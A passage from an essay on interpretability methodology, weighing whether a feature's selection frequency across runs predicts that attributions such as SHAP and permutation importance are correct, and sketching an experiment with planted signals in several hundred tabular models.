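In the middle row, passing the check raises an explanation's chance of being correct only from 50% to 62%, while failing lowers it to 11%. This asymmetry depends on correct explanations usually passing. They may not if, for example, the runs mix prompts that the model handles in different ways.

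### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how often features with a given selection frequency are correct. Wallsberger and colleagues come closest, but they give one stability score for each method and dataset. An auditor would want to know what share of the features selected in at least 90% of runs are ones the model uses.

Researchers could test this by extending the earlier experiment on the error bounds, which already includes close proxies for the important features. They could train several hundred tabular models and plant a signal in a random half of them, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did with images. For each model, they would record every feature's selection frequency and check whether changing that feature alone changes the output. They would then group the features by frequency and plot the share in each group that the model uses, with a separate curve for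 each attribution method.

The number of rows should stay fixed within each curve, because more rows can increase both frequency and correctness. Features in the same model are not independent, so precision depends mainly on the number of models. If each of 400 models contributed one high-frequency feature and 90% of these were correct, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points. That would be precise enough to tell whether features with a frequency of 0.9 are correct equally often under SHAP and permutation importance.
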